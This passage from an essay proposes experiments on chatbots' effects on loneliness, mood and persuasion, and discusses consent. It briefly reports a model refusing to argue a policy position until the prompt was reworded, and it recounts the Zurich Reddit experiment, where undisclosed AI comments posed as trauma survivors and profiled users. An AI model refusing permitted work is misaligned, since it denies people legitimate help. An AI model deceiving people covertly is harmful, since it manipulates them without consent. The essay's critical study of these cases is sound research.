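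People in the 14-day group were also paid more, receiving $80 if they complied, while those in the one-day group received $5.71. The larger sum may explain why more of the 14-day group stayed in the study, and it could also have cheered them up or made them want to report a benefit. On the other hand, about a fifth of those who finished the 14 days used AI at some point during that time, which would make the measured effect too small.

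### Less AI, or a cooler one

A larger trial could combine this method with Kirk and colleagues' altered models. It would assign existing users to an ordinary assistant, a warmer version, a cooler version, or no assistant for eight weeks. Everyone would agree in advance to accept any assignment and would receive the same payment.

Participants would report their mood on their phones at random moments, along with how many people they had talked to and for how long. These reports rely less on memory than a questionnaire about the past month. Contact with other people should be measured separately from the desire for it, because a person can want company without having it. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than word-game players after one and two weeks, although the groups didn't differ in loneliness.

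Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 people per arm, or 800 if baseline answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones. If 1,600 people per arm finished the study, half of them heavy users, researchers could analyse heavy and ordinary users separately. They would have to recruit 8,000 people in total if one in five dropped out.

If AI displaces human contact, people without an assistant should see others more and feel less lonely than those with an ordinary one. If warmth makes this worse, people with the warm version should have the least contact. If chatbots instead comfort people who would otherwise be alone, mood should be worse without one, especially among heavy users, and better with the warm version than with the ordinary one. If all the differences fall within 0.10 SD, that would support the view that a chatbot's emotional effects on most adults are too small to worry about,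 but would provide no evidence about the few who end up in hospital.

### Rare harms

Suppose that 0.1% of people have a serious crisis during a trial's eight weeks, and a certain chatbot doubles this to 0.2%. The number needed per arm is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 people

A two-arm experiment would need 47,000 people to detect even a doubling, which is a large effect. That is more than 40% of Prolific's active American users.

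The calculation also assumes that researchers recognise every crisis. If they relied on a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier invented example, the flagged share would rise only from 0.15% to 0.23%. The trial would then need about 46,600 people per arm, roughly twice the original estimate.

Only the providers have enough users to detect small changes in rare outcomes. A provider could release a slightly less warm version of its chatbot to half of its users at random and compare how many in each group show signs of distress. With a million accounts per group, it could detect a rise from 0.1% to about 0.113%. But it would see only what people typed. Someone in crisis may stop writing altogether, and users might tell a less warm chatbot less about their problems. A convincing trial would therefore need some participants' permission to check their medical records.

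Outside researchers have much more limited access. Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside partners could use its system to analyse samples of conversations from April and May 2026. The company paid for the runs and manually reviewed every group of results before sharing it, partly to protect users' privacy. It has also put a dataset from its Insights programme online, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. This access helps researchers describe how people use Claude, but it doesn't let them assign users to different versions or learn how those users are doing a month later, both of which they would need to measure harm. A company review before publication also means the company could withhold an embarrassing result.

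It would be better if the provider delivered the versions while an independent group drew up the random assignment, held the outcome data and published the analysis. That group would also need the power to stop the trial early if one version was clearly doing harm.

### Outages, releases and retirements

Sometimes events create something close to an experiment. An outage cuts off millions of people at once, and a company may give a new model to some customers weeks before others. Researchers can use such a natural experiment by comparing the people affected with similar people who weren't:

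effect = change among affected users − change among unaffected users

Suppose a company retires a popular model, and its users' average mood falls from 64 to 58 out of 100. Among users of another model, mood falls from 65 to 63 over the same weeks:

(58 − 64) − (63 − 65) = −4 points

The estimate is only as good as the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

| Event | Comparison | What could go wrong |
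|---|---|---|
| Outage lasting hours | The same users at the same hour in other weeks, and users of a service that stayed up | Affected users switch to a rival, or the outage coincides with an unusual day |
| Staggered release | Customers still waiting for the new version | The company chose early customers because they pay more or use it more |
| Retirement of a model | Users of the company's other models, matched by earlier use | People who kept using the old model were more attached, and were already changing differently |

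Outages are the weakest source of evidence on beliefs, because a few hours without a chatbot are unlikely to change anyone's politics, but they could show whether people contact friends instead or just wait. Even when access disappears for weeks, users switching to alternatives is a serious problem. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that people in Italy turned to tools to bypass the block after the country's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in spring 2023.

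Staggered releases are more useful, particularly if the company agrees to randomise the order in which customers receive the model. The release then becomes a proper experiment at almost no extra cost. Without randomisation, researchers can at least check whether the early and late groups were changing in parallel before the release. They should compare early customers only with those still waiting, because customers who received the model last month may still be changing in response to it. Anthropic chose one of the samples in its pilot to span a model release, so that the research organisation METR could compare how people used Anthropic's coding tool before and after. This is a good start, but no group kept the old model, so other changes in those weeks could explain a difference.

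Retiring a model comes closest to testing users' attachment to it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because many users complained. Researchers would want users' daily reports of mood and social contact for the three months before and after a retirement. If the model had been displacing human contact, people should see others more after losing it. A drop in mood that disappears within two weeks would suggest disappointment, while a lasting one would suggest that users had relied on the model for something they couldn't easily replace. Neither would show that they were better off for having used it, since people can miss something that was bad for them.

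These studies only work if the surveys are already running before the event, so researchers would need a standing panel that reports a few times a week for a year or more. If one member in five used the affected product, a panel of about 8,000 would provide the 1,570 affected people needed to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. But they would all experience the outage on the same day, so even with a million members, researchers couldn't rule out something else that happened that day as the cause. Similar results from several separate events would be much more convincing than a result from one large event.

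### Four accounts of the same facts

Researchers could test Rosenberg's denial thesis more cheaply by writing up the same facts about AI in four ways. A dismissive account would call the output slop or autocomplete, and a neutral one would avoid judgement. A critical but serious account would describe a flawed product that companies oversell but that still affects people, and an alarmed one would present the facts as an emergency. Independent readers would check that all four accounts contained the same facts, so that the trial tested framing rather than differences in information.

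One article is a weak treatment compared with years of headlines, so participants would receive a weekly ten-minute newsletter for six weeks. Researchers would then measure three outcomes over the following year.

The first is forecast accuracy. Participants would give probabilities for about 40 events that will or won't happen within 12 months, such as whether a certain share of employers will adopt rules on AI. The usual score is the squared error:

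score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 20% to an event that happened would score 0.64, and someone who gave it 70% would score 0.09. Roughly half of the events should be ones that experts expect not to happen. If nearly all the events happened, alarmed readers would score well just by giving every event a high probability.

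To measure preparation, researchers would offer participants things that take effort, such as a free course on using AI at work, a session on setting limits for a child's chatbot use, or help with writing to a representative. Three months later, they would count the completed actions. They would also need to record the type of action, because dismissive framing may leave people prepared for some effects and not others.

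Finally, participants would talk to a persuasive chatbot in what appeared to be a separate study. This step could follow *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which measured attitudes and trust in AI before the warning and again after at least three exchanges with the chatbot. The topics need to be chosen carefully. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used 60 policy positions on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, because protection can't be measured if there is no persuasion. It also reports that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten test runs, until the wording was softened.

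Readers can be wrong to resist a chatbot, so testing whether they resist isn't enough. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions that participants held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Half of the readers should therefore talk to a chatbot that corrects a misconception, and half to one that argues for one side of a contested policy.

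| Position | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive framing leaves people unprepared | Dismissive readers expect too little and complete fewer actions than neutral readers | They complete as many actions, even if they expect less |
| Scepticism protects people | Dismissive readers resist one-sided arguments but still accept corrections | They resist both, or neither |
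| Critics of AI prepare as well as anyone | Critical-but-serious readers act as often as alarmed ones | They act less, or only on a narrow set of problems |
| Alarm is the best preparation | Alarmed readers act most and forecast at least as well as neutral ones | They forecast worse, or act no more |

Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires about 1,570 people per arm, or 6,280 in total, before allowing for dropout. If the researchers compare all three slanted accounts with the neutral one and want to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they need about 2,100 per arm. For persuasion, 0.10 SD is a useful effect size to aim to detect because it is 28% of the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation in Kalla's experiment, and the message about bias reduced persuasion by the same proportion.

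If all the differences were smaller than 0.10 SD, Rosenberg's thesis would be hard to defend, though he could reply that six newsletters can't undo what people have read for years. The fairest test of that reply would use participants with no settled opinion of AI.

### People who leave, and data that already exist

Several long studies already exist, but dropout limits what they can show. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from Italian adults who each talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety, or health misinformation. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 (29% of those registered) also passed the quality checks. If people who disliked the chatbot left early, the average opinion of it among those remaining would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

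Talk2AI also had no control group without a chatbot. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion, but the users of slanted writing assistants were poor at judging this. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, so the chats were unlike ordinary ones. One sample answer in the paper, presented as a participant's current thoughts on climate change, reads like a bulleted encyclopaedia entry and may have come from a chatbot. The data are still useful for comparing the four models, which the researchers assigned at random, and for studying how arguments develop over several weeks.

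*Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. How long people used Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being, but those who said they used AI deliberately reported higher well-being. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026) reports that respondents' confidence in their own capabilities fell slightly over the six months, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Changes in Claude use didn't explain the decline.

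Only 28% of the original participants completed the second survey, and Diario TI's *Anthropic* reports that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Their well-being would be the most informative. The study also had no comparison group of non-users, though Anthropic is preparing one with young people who do and don't use Claude. That will only partly help, because young people who avoid chatbots probably differ in other ways from those who use them.

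*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots twice and proposes that companionship lowers well-being by reducing time with other people. Among those who kept using a chatbot, the intensity of their use had no direct association with later well-being (0.00, interval −0.11 to 0.11), so any harm would have to come through lost contact. Zhao and colleagues' trial makes this explanation more plausible, since people who gave up AI saw others more. Two surveys can't confirm the explanation, because losing contact with friends may also lead people to chatbots.

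To keep people in a trial for months, researchers can pay everyone equally, spread the payments out and keep surveys short. The control task also needs to be interesting enough that people stay. Guingrich and Graziano's participants did their daily task on about 6.6 days a week whether they were talking to Replika or playing word games, which suggests that this is possible. Researchers should also follow up people who stop using the assigned chatbot and count them in their original group. Leaving them out would undo the randomisation, because the trial would compare only people who liked their condition enough to continue.

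### Consent

Experiments on covert influence have an obvious ethical problem, which a team at the University of Zurich handled badly in a case from 2025. Over about four months, the team posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without disclosing that AI had written them. Some comments claimed personal experience, for example as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

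The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had agreed to argue with strangers but not to take part in a study. The researchers defended the experiment as important and said they had checked every comment for harm, but decided not to publish.

The design had a scientific advantage because participants were unpaid, cared about the subject, and announced publicly when they had changed their minds. It was realistic because they didn't know they were in an experiment, but that secrecy also made it wrong. Without a published paper, outsiders can't properly check the draft's claim that the AI was several times as persuasive as human commenters. Researchers could also have learned much of this in less harmful ways. Later contests between AI and human persuaders also hid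 who was human, but the participants had at least agreed to take part in a study.

For the trial of slant and frequency, researchers could state in the consent form that the chatbot might favour certain views, without specifying which ones or when. Participants would learn everything at the end and could then withdraw their data. The comparison between slanted and balanced versions would be fair, since everyone would have read the same form. But such warnings tend to reduce persuasion, so the effect might be smaller than among unsuspecting users. Researchers could estimate this reduction by giving some participants a more specific warning and measuring how much further the effect falls.

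The trials of warmth and rare harms raise a harder question about consent, because providers can already change a chatbot's manner without asking anyone. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread, and relied on its general terms of use for consent. Many people were angry when the results appeared in 2014. It would be odd, though, if a company could give a warmer model to all its users but needed special permission to give it to half of them and measure the harm. A sensible rule would require explicit consent for testing any version a company wouldn't otherwise release, and for linking chats to medical records. For comparing two versions it would release anyway, public notice, an easy way to opt out and independent oversight might be enough, provided the trial excluded children and people in known crisis.
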